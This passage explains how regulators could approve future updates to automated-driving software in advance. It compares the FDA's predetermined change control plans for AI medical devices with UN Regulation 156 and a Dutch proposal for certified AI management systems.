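NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and improvements after deployment among the possible topics. Comments are open until July 2027. Because the guidance is voluntary, it would not make prior approval a requirement in the US.

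### Approving future changes in advance

US medical-device regulation offers a way between approving every update and leaving the decision to the manufacturer. Since a change in the law in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Its guidance for software that uses artificial intelligence asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes;
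- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing each change;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

If a later change fits the plan and passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can install it without a new application. If it fails the tests, the manufacturer can't install it under the plan. The plan can include automatic changes and changes that differ from one hospital to another, so it could in principle cover a model that learns in use. But the learning can't be unlimited, because the FDA has to be able to assess the changes beforehand.

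A comparable plan for a car might allow the manufacturer to retrain only the path planner, using new recordings of roundabouts. The perception layers would have to stay identical. Each new planner would have to react within 0.1 s, meet the fixed limit on rule violations, and pass 3,000 scenarios newly drawn from those the approved version had passed. The plan would also state how to divide the permitted statistical error among releases, and which events during use would require the manufacturer to restore the old planner.

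None of the driving rules above has a full equivalent. Under Regulation 156, an authority certifies the manufacturer's update process in advance, and the manufacturer can install changes that don't affect the approval. But the regulation doesn't let an authority approve a specified series of changes to driving behaviour along with the tests each must pass.

The closest proposal came from the Netherlands in October 2026. It would add a certified management system for artificial intelligence, covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid repeat approvals when a model is updated. Approval would apply to the organisation that makes the changes, whereas the FDA approves particular changes and their tests. This difference matters for a fixed safety criterion because a well-run organisation can still release a model that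 fails it, for example by driving past a stopped school bus.
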